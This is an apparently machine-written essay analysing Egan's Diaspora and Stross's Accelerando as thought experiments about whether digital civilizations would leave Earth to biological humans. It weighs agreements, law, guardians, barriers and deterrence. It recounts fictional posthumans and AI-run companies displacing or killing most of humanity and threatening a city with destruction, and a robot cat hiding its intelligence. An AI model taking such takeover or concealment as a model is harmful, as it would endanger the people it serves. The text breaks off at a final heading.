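# Science fiction in which Earth is left to unenhanced humans beside digital civilizations

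## The stories, their terms and the kinds of guarantee

In one strand of science fiction, humanity divides into two populations. Biological people stay on Earth, or try to, while minds that run as software occupy the rest of the solar system. The software minds far outnumber the people on Earth and usually think much faster, which raises the question of what, if anything, would stop them from taking the planet.

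Two novels develop the idea at length. Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens with the chapter *Orphanogenesis*, set in May 2975, when most people are software "citizens" of communities called polises, each with shared hardware and its own charter. Biological people, called fleshers, live on Earth, and a third group, the gleisners, are software minds in humanoid robot bodies who live mostly in space. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) starts in the early twenty-first century and follows three generations of one family as machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. By the story's 2070s, Earth still exists, but Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon are being dismantled for raw material to make computers.

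In this report, an unenhanced human is a biological person whose body and mind have not been altered by technology beyond the ancestral range. A digital civilization is a society whose members are software. A posthuman is any being descended from or made by humans, with abilities far outside the human range. An Earth reserve is an arrangement that keeps Earth for biological humans while digital minds live and build elsewhere, and its guarantee is whatever maintains that arrangement.

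### Minds as software

Uploading means copying a mind from a brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, outlines a procedure for scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Engineers would need a complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but they would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. The computer would then apply the rules over and over.

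Sandberg and Bostrom called brain emulation "only a theoretical technology", and *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* calls it "possibly not even feasible in theory". Still, Stross started from real neuroscience. The first creatures uploaded in *Accelerando* are lobsters, beginning with the stomatogastric ganglion, a small knot of nerve cells that drives the animal's stomach. Sandberg and Bostrom cite the same ganglion as one of the rare networks for which scientists had a model not much simpler than the real thing.

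A digital civilization could also arise without any scanning. In Konishi, the polis where Egan's *Diaspora* opens, new citizens grow inside a computer from a "mind seed", a string of a billion short instruction codes that serves as a genome. The founders translated the first seeds from human DNA nine centuries before the story begins. Other polises assemble their new citizens from standard components. The difference could matter to people on Earth. An upload may be kind to them because it remembers having a body and has relatives who still have theirs, but a citizen grown from a seed has no such memories.

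Egan's citizens are software, and their hardware lets them think about 800 times as fast as a flesher, so a day on Earth can hold more than two years of a citizen's experience, and a century can hold eighty thousand years. Early in *Orphanogenesis*, a newly forming mind comes across a live feed from a drone approaching a pride of lions in East Africa. The picture seems "intractably frozen", and the mind soon moves on. Citizens can also slow themselves down, and gleisners choose to live at human pace because they think it keeps them in touch with the physical world.

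Software is also easy to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom list back-up copies among the attractions of uploading, and they think the economic effect of copyable brains could be immense. A human population takes about twenty years to produce a working adult, while a digital one can add a worker in the time it takes to write a file, if it has spare hardware. Stross treats the consequences partly as comedy. His heroine Amber sends a copy of herself off on a starship while her original stays behind, marries, has a son named Sirhan, goes bankrupt and dies. The copy returns after about twenty-eight years to find Sirhan suing her for nearly two decades of child support, under a rule that makes copies liable for one another's debts. His mother had kept restarting his childhood in the hope of a better result, so he lived through the years from two to seventeen several hundred times before he turned eighteen.

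### Computronium and the Matrioshka brain

Computronium is matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Darling's encyclopedia entry *Matrioshka brain* describes it as material engineered at the atomic scale to process information. The term also suggests a way to value matter, by how much it computes. In the first chapter of *Accelerando*, the inventor Manfred Macx, Amber's father, complains that the solar system is a dead loss and proposes to measure it in computer instructions per second per milligram. "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working," he says. By that measure, mountains and oceans have no value. Manfred wants to start with low-mass bodies, such as the Moon and Mars, and turn them into swarms of small processors linked by laser.

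His scheme ends with a Matrioshka brain, named after the Russian dolls, which is a set of computer shells nested around a star. The innermost shell computes with the starlight it collects and radiates its waste heat outwards. The next shell runs on that heat at a lower temperature, and so on until the outermost shell's waste heat is too feeble to use. Robert Bradbury (1999), who originated the idea, explains in the mailing-list post *Reversible computing & MBrains* that different shells would use different materials because each kind of computer has its own limit on operating temperature.

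Apart from the supply of starlight, the main reason to build something so large is heat. Bradbury quotes about 10¹² watts for each cubic metre of one very dense design, roughly the output of a thousand large power stations, and concludes that nobody could keep a solid cubic metre of it running for long, so the computers have to be spread out. The cooler outer shells also need more radiator area for the same amount of heat, and Bradbury guessed that radiators and cooling fluid would weigh far more than the computers themselves. A civilization that builds this way therefore uses a great deal of ordinary matter, and any shell inside Earth's orbit intercepts sunlight on its way to Earth.

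### Six things that could keep Earth in human hands

The simplest protection for Earth is that digital minds have no interest in it. They might ignore it if asteroids gave them material that was easier to obtain, or if simulated worlds took up all their attention. This could keep Earth safe for generations, but nobody would have promised to leave it alone, and the protection would end if digital minds found a use for something there.

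An agreement adds a promise. Two neighbours who share a driveway agree that neither will park in it. They need no judge, because either could block the other's car in and both have to go on living there. This works well between parties of similar strength. Once one neighbour can do as he likes, it is less clear what would make him keep the promise, though habit and self-respect may help.

Law and property rights also bind people who were not part of the original bargain. If a woman refuses to sell her house and a developer builds office blocks on the rest of the street, the courts protect her title against him and against whoever buys his company, even though he never promised her anything. Stross describes Earth in the 2070s in almost the same way, as "preserved for now like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". This protection fails if the courts will not enforce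 it against the strong, and the owner can still lose the house legally, through a bad sale or an unpaid tax bill.

A guardian is a third party strong enough to keep the others away. An everyday example is a trustee who manages an inheritance for a small child. The child cannot check the accounts or dismiss the trustee, so the child depends on the trustee's character and on whoever supervises the trustee. The guardian of a planet of unenhanced humans would presumably be a digital mind, and perhaps nobody could supervise it.

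A physical barrier works even against those who would break any promise, so the humans it protects do not need to know what those outside intend. But barriers become outdated as technology improves, and humans who could not build one themselves would have to trust its builder not to open it.

The last kind of guarantee is a threat from the humans themselves. People often leave a wasps' nest under the eaves alone because the space isn't worth the stings, but the wasps lose that protection once someone sells a cheap spray. Copying weakens this guarantee in particular, because a mind with back-ups on several worlds has much less to fear from the destruction of any one of them.

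Most real protections combine several kinds of guarantee. The woman in the old house has a lock on her door and a title deed, and the developer may never have much wanted her plot. When a story has several guarantees, it helps to work out which one protects the humans, because the others may all fail once that one does.

### Four questions for every story

The same four questions apply to any version of the reserve, whichever guarantee its author chose:

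1. Who promises to leave Earth alone?
2. Why would they keep the promise?
3. What would they gain by breaking it?
4. What could the humans do then?

It is hard to say who makes the promise. If Earth is safe only because a digital civilization has no interest in it, nobody has promised anything, and the civilization could change its mind without breaking a commitment. Copying makes the question harder, because if one mind signs a treaty and then makes a thousand copies of itself, someone has to decide whether the copies are bound too. The court that pursues Amber has a rule for this, at least for debts, and bailiffs to enforce it. A treaty over Earth would need a similar rule and some way to make the copies obey it.

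The second and third questions belong together because a reason for keeping a promise only has to outweigh the gain from breaking it, and both can change. A digital civilization that has just begun to use the asteroids has little to gain from Earth, but it may have more to gain when the asteroids run out. This creates a commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise from a party that will later be strong enough to break it without consequences.

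The difference in speed matters mostly for guarantees that rely on a remedy after a breach. Suppose the humans discover a breach and their governments spend a week deciding how to respond. For minds that run 800 times faster, that week lasts about fifteen years. A remedy that depends on humans noticing a breach and reacting to it is therefore worth little, unless they have arranged the reaction in advance or some digital party acts for them.

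### Three different reserves

"Earth for humans" can describe three arrangements, which readers tend to confuse. The first reserves the planet for unenhanced humans. The second reserves it for all biological people, including those who have rewritten their own genes. The third keeps it free of digital hardware. Each requires a different guarantee, and a story can include one without the other two.

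A reserve for all biological people gives the unenhanced no protection from their altered neighbours, who might be cleverer and longer-lived and might want the same land. A reserve for the unenhanced alone would need someone to decide who qualifies and to deal with those who do not. Banning digital minds' hardware from Earth would deny them a dangerous foothold, but it would also remove their stake in keeping the planet intact.

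The clearest example of an unenhanced human in *Accelerando* is Amber's mother Pamela, who refuses implants and back-ups into extreme old age. She travels to Saturn in her original body, so the unenhanced are not confined to Earth. Earth's biosphere has been in critical condition for decades, with outbreaks of self-replicating machines, thylacines and dragons, so the planet is not a sanctuary for old-fashioned nature.

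*Diaspora* comes closest to a reserve for all biological people, whom it calls fleshers. Danny Yee's review (2000) divides them into "statics", who have tried to stay near the ancestral form, and "exuberants", who have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically. A post in The New Atlantis describes the strangest of the exuberants, the dream apes, who have given up speech. The unenhanced are thus one of several groups on the planet, and Kirkus Reviews notes that the fleshers as a whole survive in enclaves on its surface. The hardware of Konishi polis, a digital community, lies two hundred metres beneath the Siberian tundra. Fibre and satellite links connect it to the other polises, and its citizens can view Earth's forests and oceans through drones whenever they like.

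## Earth left alone by agreement in Greg Egan's Diaspora

Polis citizens are the great majority of the population in *Diaspora*, gleisners are a distant second, and biological people, called fleshers, are the smallest group. In *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997), Egan said that most of human civilization in the novel has moved inside computers, with "some organic humans still around". The fleshers nevertheless have the surface of the Earth almost to themselves, with no wall or guardian to help them keep it.

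The division began in the late twenty-first century, when engineers learned to convert a living brain into a molecular computer that worked the same way. Most people converted. Egan calls this migration the Introdus, reversing "exodus". The publisher Hachette India calls the people who stayed behind "holdouts". The novel gives few details of the period. In *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, a forum discussion at the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, Rynn (2018) infers that it was a time of climate damage, overpopulation and economic collapse, and that the fleshers have spent the centuries since repairing the planet without help from the polises.

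### Who lives on Earth in 2975

Most fleshers have altered their genes, as the reviewer in Call to Reason's *A Book* points out, and some have become stranger than the software citizens. Some exuberants only resist disease or live much longer, while others have remade themselves to live in the sea or the air. Only the statics are ordinary humans, though readers often picture the fleshers in general that way. A blog review, *Diaspora, Greg Egan* (2014), introduces the fleshers as people we would see as "normal".

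Publishers Weekly notes that the engineered mutations have caused communication problems across the whole species, and by 2975 they have made a single flesher civilization impossible. A group called the Bridgers is trying to repair the damage. Each Bridger alters his or her own mind a little differently, so that each can understand the next and together they form a chain between kinds of people who could not otherwise understand one another.

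The Bridgers' colony near the ruins of Atlanta differs greatly from old-fashioned rural life. As Rynn remembers the book, the colony is in a rainforest where daytime temperatures reach 45°C. The plants move aside for anyone who gives off the right scent, and the colonists mention in passing that they no longer age.

Egan's Earth is a reserve for biological people of every kind, who share it with the buried hardware of the Konishi polis. The polis doesn't need air, rain or crops, so something could ruin the surface without harming Konishi's citizens.

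### What the gleisners agreed to

Egan only implies that there was an agreement. Long before the story opens, the gleisners seem to have agreed to leave Earth to the fleshers to avoid conflict between the two groups. The gleisners now live in space, mostly in the asteroid belt. Egan never gives the agreement's terms or mentions a treaty text, list of parties, court or penalty for a breach, so calling it a formal treaty goes beyond the novel.

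It is hard to say who could have made such an agreement, since the fleshers have no common government and no Bridger or static could sign for the speechless dream apes. It is also unclear whom the agreement covers. Early in the novel, Yatima, the orphan whose birth opens the book, visits Atlanta with Inoshiro, a proudly delinquent friend, in two gleisner bodies abandoned on Earth long before. The agreement was presumably meant to keep away software minds in robot bodies, but these two are citizens and only their bodies are gleisner. Whether the agreement applies to them never comes up, because two of the Bridgers, Orlando Venetti and Liana Zabini, welcome them.

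The polises may have their own understanding with the fleshers. Another reader in Rynn's discussion recalls passing mentions that the two sides had separated their communication networks after "abuses on both sides", and that the polises hide their hardware for security. This is one reader's memory of the book, so it is only limited evidence. If it is right, the two sides keep the peace partly by having little contact.

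The gleisners' departure also had a drawback that nobody in the story seems to have considered. Because gleisners live at human pace, they were the digital minds best suited to dealing with fleshers. After they left, the fleshers' nearest digital neighbours were the citizens, who were far faster and had no bodies.

### Why the digital minds stay away

The gleisners can easily keep their promise to leave Earth alone, because their robot bodies need no air or soil and there is plenty of room elsewhere. They are more eager to explore and settle new territory than the other digital population, so it matters that they are the ones who made a promise and that they have somewhere else to go. They eventually send a fleet of 63 ships towards the 21 nearest stars.

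The citizens have no such appetite, and a polis is tiny. Carter-Zimmerman, a polis devoted to physics, later sends a thousand copies of itself to the stars, and Egan describes each copy as about ten centimetres long. If each were a solid cube of that size, all thousand would fit into one cubic metre. A citizen who wants a bigger house or a new planet can have a simulated one, using a small fraction of the material a real one would need. On this picture, the citizens would gain almost nothing by taking Earth from the fleshers, whatever Earth's share of the solar system's matter and sunlight.

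The citizens also have little to fear from the fleshers, so they lack their best motive for attacking a weak neighbour before it grows strong. Konishi keeps back-up copies throughout the solar system. Egan regards this as a matter of logic and told Russell Blackford in a 2009 interview that "if we become software, we will make backups". A flesher army that somehow dug down to the Siberian hardware would destroy only one copy of Konishi.

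The citizens' values also favor leaving Earth alone. They look down on the gleisners' plans to spread through the galaxy, which they consider fit only for "bacteria with spaceships". A thinking being can decide when it has enough, unlike bacteria, which know no better and have no choice but to multiply into every available space. This attitude protects Earth more strongly than indifference would. A civilization with no interest in new territory might still take some when it became convenient, but the citizens would have to become something they despise to do the same.

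Their upbringing may add to this. In Egan's opening chapter, a new mind in Konishi becomes a citizen as soon as it is self-aware, and from then on nobody can alter it without its consent. The founders built this rule into the deepest level of the polis, so it does not depend on custom or law. The rule is so strict that a citizen who goes mad may suffer for ages because no one has permission to help. Egan does not extend it to fleshers, but people who have always lived under it would presumably be slow to take over someone else's body or home.

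The arrangement has also lasted a very long time. Egan dates his first chapter by the polises' own clock, which started in January 2065 and counts the seconds a citizen can experience. By May 2975, the clock has counted more than 23 trillion of these seconds, or about 741,000 years. Whenever the gleisners made their promise, the citizens have had ages by their own reckoning to covet the fleshers' land, and they have left it alone.

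That record is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from a period when the citizens were content and nobody had much reason to want the surface. It doesn't show how they would behave if they were tempted. The citizens also differ in outlook. Yee notes that some polises have charters that encourage life inside simulated worlds, while others try to stay in touch with the physical one. The fleshers' safety therefore depends on many separate communities all continuing to want little.

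The contempt could also be a problem in itself. The New Atlantis interprets the remark about bacteria as scorn for embodied minds in general, although the remark is most directly about colonizing space. If the broader reading is right, the same contempt that keeps citizens off the fleshers' land also makes them unlikely to ask how the fleshers are doing.

### Four days' warning

The test comes from two neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, that orbit each other in the constellation Lacerta. The pair loses energy by giving off gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, so the stars gradually spiral together. According to the novel's accepted physics, they should not merge for another seven million years. Karpal, a gleisner astronomer who lives on the Moon, is tracking the orbit with a gravitational-wave detector when he notices irregularities. He works out that the stars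 are about to merge and that a burst of radiation will reach Earth within four days. Because the waves travel at the speed of light, he is watching something that has already happened, and nobody can prevent it.

At 800 times human speed, a citizen experiences four days as 3,200 days, or almost nine years. A citizen could use that time to learn a new branch of physics or draft a thousand plans. The fleshers had only the four days. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up physical work, such as digging a tunnel or travelling on foot, and persuasion has to happen at the listener's pace. For every hour that a citizen spends in a robot body talking to fleshers, a friend back in the polis can live through more than a month.

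Yatima and Inoshiro go back to Atlanta in the abandoned bodies and ask a conference of fleshers to move into the polises, or at least to take shelter. Many refuse, and others do not grasp the urgency in time. A static diplomat stirs up suspicion that the story is a trick to frighten or force everyone into a second Introdus.

The suspicion was understandable. Introdus nanomachines, each about the size of a virus, take a human body apart and record the state of the brain while they turn it into a crystalline computer. Citizens find nothing frightening in this, and Konishi's library includes a picture of a "calm, naked figure disintegrating beneath a grey swarm of nanomachines". A flesher who had refused the procedure for a lifetime would see it differently. Two strangers had arrived with news of a catastrophe, and the escape they recommended was the one thing the fleshers had always turned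 down. Kidnappers would have brought the same machines and made much the same speech, so the fleshers could not tell from either whether the strangers were honest.

The visitors were also making an extraordinary scientific claim, that the established forecast of seven million years was too long by a factor of more than 600 million. The theory behind that forecast had dominated physics for about nine hundred years, and the evidence for the new claim came from a gleisner on the Moon. A careful flesher could have asked for the data and checked them in a month, but there wasn't that much time.

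The burst arrives shortly after the conference. Gamma rays at this intensity break up nitrogen molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the resulting compounds destroy the ozone layer and fall as acid rain. In the novel, this ruins the atmosphere and causes a mass extinction. The gleisners and the polises survive because they had long ago hardened their equipment against cosmic radiation.

Liana dies. Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a short wiki entry, records that Orlando is mortally injured in a storm set off by the burst, and that Yatima then uses Introdus nanoware on him, which kills his body as it scans it. Over the next few years, Yatima and other citizens and gleisners search for survivors, who are slowly suffocating, starving or being poisoned, and offer to upload them.

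The disaster changes the rescuers too. According to Literary Hub's *In Praise of the Info Dump*, many of Konishi's citizens give up on biological life and reprogram themselves to value only private pleasures. Inoshiro, traumatized by the deaths, installs self-reinforcing beliefs that end all concern for the physical world. Yatima cannot undo this and leaves for Carter-Zimmerman, which sends out the thousand copies of itself partly to learn why the accepted physics had failed.

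### A promise that everyone kept

The gleisners stayed in space and the polises took no land, as agreed, but the fleshers still lost the planet. The agreement kept digital minds out for centuries, but it gave the fleshers no reason to believe a warning and did not require anyone to protect them.

Trust would have required regular contact. The fleshers could have had a share in Karpal's detector, or a permanent representative from the polises whose word they had already checked on smaller matters. Instead, two citizens delivered the warning. Their main qualification was an unauthorized visit years before, and they travelled in machines that another group had thrown away. Between the two visits, a citizen could have lived through eight centuries in each Earth year. Konishi's citizens had ample time to get to know their neighbours, but most were inward-looking and had no interest in doing so,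 which made them harmless to the fleshers but also left them strangers.

A duty to protect the fleshers would have required the polises to act long before the emergency, because deep shelters with stores of food and clean air take years to build. The polises had the knowledge and the time, but the fleshers might have objected. A digital civilization that tunnels under people's towns and stocks the tunnels with medical nanomachines looks very much like an invader, and the agreement existed to prevent intrusions. Protecting the fleshers and leaving them alone conflict only partly, because fleshers could have dug and run their own shelters using nothing from outside except drawings and astronomical data.

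Uploading saved Orlando, if a faithful copy of a person is that person, as the novel assumes. But it could not save the way of life on Earth that the reserve was meant to protect. Literary Hub calls the outcome the extinction of the fleshers, and that way of life is gone, however many individuals survive as software. The survivors' consent is also doubtful. Konishi's founders went to great lengths to ensure that nobody could alter a citizen without permission, but a person who must choose between uploading and suffocation is not giving permission in any ordinary sense. The rescuers can hardly be blamed for making the offer, since by then they had no better one to make.

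Some of the fleshers' culture survives. When the travellers later meet an intelligent alien species, Orlando makes contact by creating many copies of himself, each with a slightly different mind, to form a chain from human to alien thought. This is the Bridgers' method carried out in software. The fleshers had refused to give up their bodies, but one generation after the burst, Orlando's son Paolo has only ever been software. Near the end of the book, Paolo decides to die and briefly takes human form. He starts to sweat and tremble, blames his "flesher instincts", and changes back with relief. The New Atlantis sees a Stoic attitude in this scene, in which the mind treats the body's fear as something to overrule.

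### Whether Egan stacks the case against the fleshers

Some readers think Egan unfairly favours the citizens. A contributor to the wiki All The Tropes finds the early chapters "so one-sided" that Egan seems to want to be the transhumanists' Ayn Rand. Rand was an American novelist whose plots served to prove her philosophy. University of Illinois Press, which publishes Karen Burnham's study of Egan, also quotes a *Times Literary Supplement* review that refers to his "sheer cold-heartedness", though the reviewer was writing about his work as a whole.

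Much in the novel supports the complaint. Egan chose a disaster that kills biological people and spares software. The moral would have seemed quite different if he had chosen a computer virus that wiped out the polises and spared the fleshers. He also made the warning true and made the leading sceptic a paranoid static. This may be why the Call to Reason reviewer saw statics as "the most dangerous" fleshers, prey to every natural phobia and irrationality, even though they are the people the burst is about to kill.

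Egan's stated aims also fit the complaint. He told Marisa O'Keeffe in a 1998 interview that he had wanted to make life as software seem perfectly ordinary and life in any kind of body "very strange and limiting". Answering a question from Carlos Pavón the same year, he mentioned a reviewer who had criticized *Diaspora* for skipping the problems of copying a personality. He said the criticism might be reasonable, since every novel has to stand alone, but he had explored those problems in other stories and did not want to repeat himself. The omission is serious for the fleshers, because if a copy is not the same person as the original, then Yatima's rescue of Orlando is a mercy killing followed by the creation of somebody new, and the fleshers who refused to upload were right about what they were refusing.

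Egan's general reply, which he also gave to Pavón, is that a novelist need not present every attitude to a subject in one book. This is a fair defence of a novel but a weaker defence of a thought experiment, where the reader needs to know which results come from the set-up and which from the author's sympathies.

Egan told Pavón that he was trying to show "dangerous extremes in both directions", and the plot supports this, because it shows the citizens who turn away from the physical world in a bad light. Inoshiro's retreat reads as a loss, and Yatima, the central character, abandons Konishi because of its indifference. The reviewer at kara.reviews points out that the characters argue about the merits of flesh and software and about how to remain human, so the book leaves the question open. The Bridgers are generous and inventive, and their project is worthwhile and necessary to the later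 plot.

Egan does not regard fleshers as lesser minds either. In the 2009 interview he told Blackford that human beings have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract thought. Others might think faster or remember more, but a human with enough patience and a large enough notebook could follow them. On that view, the fleshers at the conference were intelligent enough but lacked time and grounds for trust. Egan also told Blackford that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval could make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park", so he does not think that only fools would resist it.

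The complaint therefore succeeds against using *Diaspora* as evidence that people who refuse uploading are irrational, or that uploading would save them, because Egan settled both matters in advance. But the weakness in the agreement does not depend on his sympathies. If he had reversed them and made the warning a lie, with the polises inventing a burst to empty the planet, the fleshers who trusted their visitors would have given up their bodies for nothing, and the suspicious diplomat would have been the hero. In both versions, the fleshers at the conference hear the same speech from the same two strangers and have four days to decide whether it is true.

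## Earth lost to economic competition in Charles Stross's Accelerando

In *Diaspora* the digital minds keep their promise about Earth, though a burst of radiation ruins the planet anyway. No one makes such a promise in *Accelerando*. Machines dismantle the neighbouring planets, humans can no longer earn a living, and Earth stays whole only until somebody finds a use for its material. Much of the damage comes through trade, debt and bankruptcy, under laws that humans wrote or at least began, and there is no war of conquest.

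SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* calls *Accelerando* the fullest attempt yet in science fiction to show what a singularity, the point after which minds smarter than human ones change the world too fast for people to follow, would do to human life. Stross first published the nine chapters as magazine stories between 2001 and 2004. He had worked as a programmer at a fast-growing company during the dot-com boom of the 1990s, and that background shows in the plot, where a kingdom can fail the way a small firm does, by joining a new market too late.

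### From riches to dismantled planets

The blog Bayesian Investor (2005) quotes a remark from the early chapters of Accelerando that humans will soon be "obsolete as economic units". The hope is to make everybody rich before that happens. Manfred Macx, the inventor at the centre of those chapters, gives his ideas away and never has to pay for anything. He believes machines will soon produce so much that sharing it out will stop being a problem.

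He is right for a time. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) follows human fortunes through the news bulletins that Stross places between scenes. In one bulletin, former rice farmers in Bangladesh harvest plastics and milk cows for silk, and the narrator expects the country to be richer than Japan within a generation.

Manfred was right about food and clothing, but he had not allowed for software minds. A person can eat only so much, while a software mind can use any amount of hardware, because it can always run faster or copy itself. The later chapters contradict Marszalski's claim that energy and computing power stop being scarce once machines begin to convert the solar system. By the 2080s, machines have turned more than half the available planetary mass between the sun and the asteroid belt into processors, yet the remaining humans still expect a fight over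 computing time.

In the 2070s the solar system holds about eleven billion people, some living and others in various kinds of software afterlife. Most are close to Earth. Roughly a thousand other intelligent species share the system. Machines that collect sunlight surround the sun so thickly that it looks like a fuzzy red ball of wool. They use the energy to lift Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon into orbit piece by piece and rebuild them as computronium, matter designed for computing.

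Earth is the only inner planet exempt from the construction project, and Stross's narrator qualifies this with "for now". An aside later in the same chapter mentions that the landmasses of the old nations are already part of the project, so even this limited exemption may be overstated.

### How human labour loses its value

Economics 2.0, the posthuman system for allocating resources, ends the good years. In a market, people find good uses for things by trial and error, starting companies that mostly fail and learning from the ones that survive. The minds of the inner solar system discover a theory for finding good uses without all the failures. Adopters trade more efficiently with one another, so each new one makes joining more attractive and staying out a greater disadvantage. Economics 2.0 destroys the last great human trading empire, which merchants ran from Hong Kong.

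Stross only hints at how Economics 2.0 works. The best hints come from Aineko, the Macx family's robot cat, which is secretly far more intelligent than the family. Ordinary money is one step removed from what people want, since they work for coins and swap the coins for bread. An option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price, is two steps removed. According to the cat, Economics 2.0 works with mathematical descriptions of each trader's desires and experiences. Amber's son Sirhan says more bluntly that money has become "quantized originality", meaning units of whatever lets one mind outmanoeuvre another. An ordinary human in such a market would be trading against opponents who had a working model of his mind.

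Sirhan also says that people who uploaded themselves in the hope of getting rich copied themselves, ran faster than real time and filled all the hardware they could get. They then found that their labour was "a permanently deflating commodity".

An invented example shows the arithmetic, which Stross does not give. Suppose an uploaded bookkeeper earns 300 a day and the hardware that runs her costs 10 a day. She profits from each copy she makes of herself, even the hundredth. Every other bookkeeper does the same, so the price of a day's bookkeeping falls towards 10. If somebody then writes a program that does the same work on hardware costing 1 a day, none of the copies can earn enough to pay for the machines they run on.

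Retraining doesn't help, because every skill humans can learn is losing its value in the same way. "You can't retrain as a seagull, can you," Sirhan says, and he thinks retooling for Economics 2.0 is just as hard. People can't live on their savings either, because an unaltered human can't know how to invest in the new system.

The remaining choice is to accept alteration. Sirhan says that the additions a human needs to take full advantage of Economics 2.0 break the thread of consciousness, leaving a log of bids and requests passing between software agents. The result is efficient, he says, but "it isn't a conscious human being in any recognizable sense". Half-measures can also do harm. When a figure with slurred speech appears on a screen, Sirhan explains that CJD, a fatal brain disease, is a common side effect of the cheaper treatments.

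This claim matters because if people could join Economics 2.0 and remain themselves, they could defend Earth from inside it. Sirhan is eighteen and not a neutral witness, since he makes the speech while promoting a business that would sell back-ups and simulated careers to people whom the new economy shuts out. Saturn's official guide for newcomers agrees with him that true participation requires "dehumanizing cognitive surgery", but the guide also comes from people who stayed out.

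Amber describes the runaway companies of the inner system as fully sentient, so Economics 2.0 may contain plenty of consciousness, though none that a human would recognize. If it does, the outcome is better than a solar system full of unconscious companies. This makes less difference to Earth's safety, because in either case nobody inside Economics 2.0 still thinks of Earth as home.

In *Accelerando*, Earth can be lost to competition even if no posthuman hates people. A posthuman that spared Earth out of kindness would have less hardware than a rival that did not, and would gradually fall behind. Egan's citizens can be content with very little because nobody is competing with them. Marszalski connects the idea with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that such competition may leave "no niche" for minds like ours.

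Amber saw where such competition leads when she visited an alien Matrioshka brain on her voyage. Its builders had vanished, leaving self-running companies that preyed on visitors and one another. She concludes that once systems for allocating resources become complex enough, people have to get out of their way or "they'll reallocate you". In her theory, the same thing happens around star after star, so the posthumans who dismantle Earth may not keep what they gain for long.

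### A debt that outlived the debtor

Law survives all this in a changed form, as Amber's bankruptcy shows. The Amber who stayed at home ruled the Ring Imperium, a small kingdom near Jupiter. When she married Sadeq, the couple had more firepower than a twentieth-century superpower, but it could not protect them from a change in the market. The kingdom had always sold energy and bought brainpower, and because it was late in joining Economics 2.0, it soon could not afford the brainpower. It went bankrupt, and its empty station eventually fell into Jupiter.

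The Amber who returns on the starship after about 28 years is liable for her other self's debts, including Sirhan's child support. The rule was meant to stop people from escaping their creditors by killing themselves and later coming back from storage.

Fast space travel created another loophole, because a traveller's clock runs slow. To close it, the payment order runs on the debtor's own time, while interest builds up on the clock at home. A traveller is therefore still bound by the order when she returns, and she owes interest for all the years that passed at home. Stross gives no rate, but at 10 per cent a year a debt grows more than fourteenfold in 28 years. Amber cannot even pay to move her crew out of the ship's computer and into bodies.

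Sirhan puts his own claim against Amber aside for the family reunion, and says he had to keep her away from the inner system. The business debts are more dangerous. Predatory companies have bought them because they suspect that Amber knows something valuable about aliens, and their bailiffs follow her to Saturn. The bailiffs threaten to blow the city apart unless its people surrender what the bailiffs want within five thousand seconds (about 83 minutes). They claim to have letters of marque, the licences with which governments once allowed private ships to seize property, from what sounds like a garbled version of the United States Congress.

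The bailiffs are themselves limited-liability companies rather than human agents of these companies. They run on an hourly accounting cycle, so they complete 8,766 accounting periods for each annual period at a human firm.

Amber asks what legal system they follow. Sirhan guesses that it is a cheap one, perhaps the one left over from her own kingdom. "Nobody bothers breaking the law out here these days," he tells her, because it is so easy to buy a ready-made legal system, adjust it and obey it. A developer in *Accelerando* can therefore choose the court, so a title deed does not protect a house from him.

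The weakness is visible from the first chapter, where the successors of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their lawyers and create new subsidiaries so fast that, by the time a tax demand arrives, the company it names no longer exists. Amber later recalls that people gave their AIs companies to make the AIs legal persons. The idea was humane, and Manfred himself worked to extend rights to nonhuman minds, but it also gave self-running companies the power to own things, sue and collect. The refugees on Saturn have therefore made it a crime to form a limited-liability company there.

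The Amber who stayed at home escaped her debts. The law attached them to her identity, so she stripped away parts of her personality and finally joined a group mind, accepting its personality in return for a complete break with the past. Humans who join Economics 2.0 also have to give up who they were.

### What Pamela remembers

Sirhan tells the story as a lesson in economics, and his grandmother Pamela interrupts him. "It wasn't that bloodless when I lived through it," she says. She tells Amber what ethnic cleansing used to mean. The strong decide that a group is worth little and herd its members into a crowded ghetto with limited resources. Later they decide that bullets cost less than bread, and that even those resources are too good for the people inside.

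Pamela says that while the posthumans were rising, many people starved in the midst of plenty or were forced to convert. Enthusiasts had called the posthumans "mind children", the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase, but she thinks "Vile Offspring" fits better.

Pamela has reasons to exaggerate, since she has held a grudge against Manfred for half a century and blames people like him for everything that followed. Amber refuses to believe her. But Amber spent those years on a starship, while Pamela lived through them as an unaltered human, the kind of person her account is about.

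The narrator indirectly supports her in the following chapter, where he describes the newest posthumans as "less overtly hostile" than those of the fifties and seventies, which implies that the earlier ones were openly hostile. Stross also supports her in a 2013 blog post, "Crib sheet: Accelerando", where he wrote that most of humanity is wiped out in the background of the novel and that the Vile Offspring bring people back in mutilated form.

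Sirhan explains why keeping humans alive stopped being profitable for anyone, and Pamela describes what happened to humans after that. Her account is also a warning about reserves, which look much like ghettos from the outside. Both gather a weak population in one place and set aside resources for it, so somebody can easily add up what the place costs and ask whether it is worth the money. There is no such total for people who are scattered through an economy and own a little of everything.

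Pamela then does more damage to Economics 2.0 than anyone else in the family. Amber's ship has brought home an alien passenger called the Slug, a self-aware financial fraud similar to a pyramid scheme, which arranged the power for the return journey in exchange for sanctuary. Pamela steals an antique space capsule from Sirhan's museum and flies out to meet the approaching bailiffs with the Slug disguised as the cat they are looking for. She dies in the encounter. Aineko predicts a bubble and a crash in the inner system's markets within twelve hours.

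The revenge is impressive for a woman over eighty with no implants, but it does not save Earth. By the next chapter, the Slug's arrival has driven the posthuman economy into a "furious survivalist arms race", and the minds that emerge are more alien than their predecessors. The system has adapted to the attack, and the humans probably could not repeat it.

### Nearly a hundred Earths, and no safer

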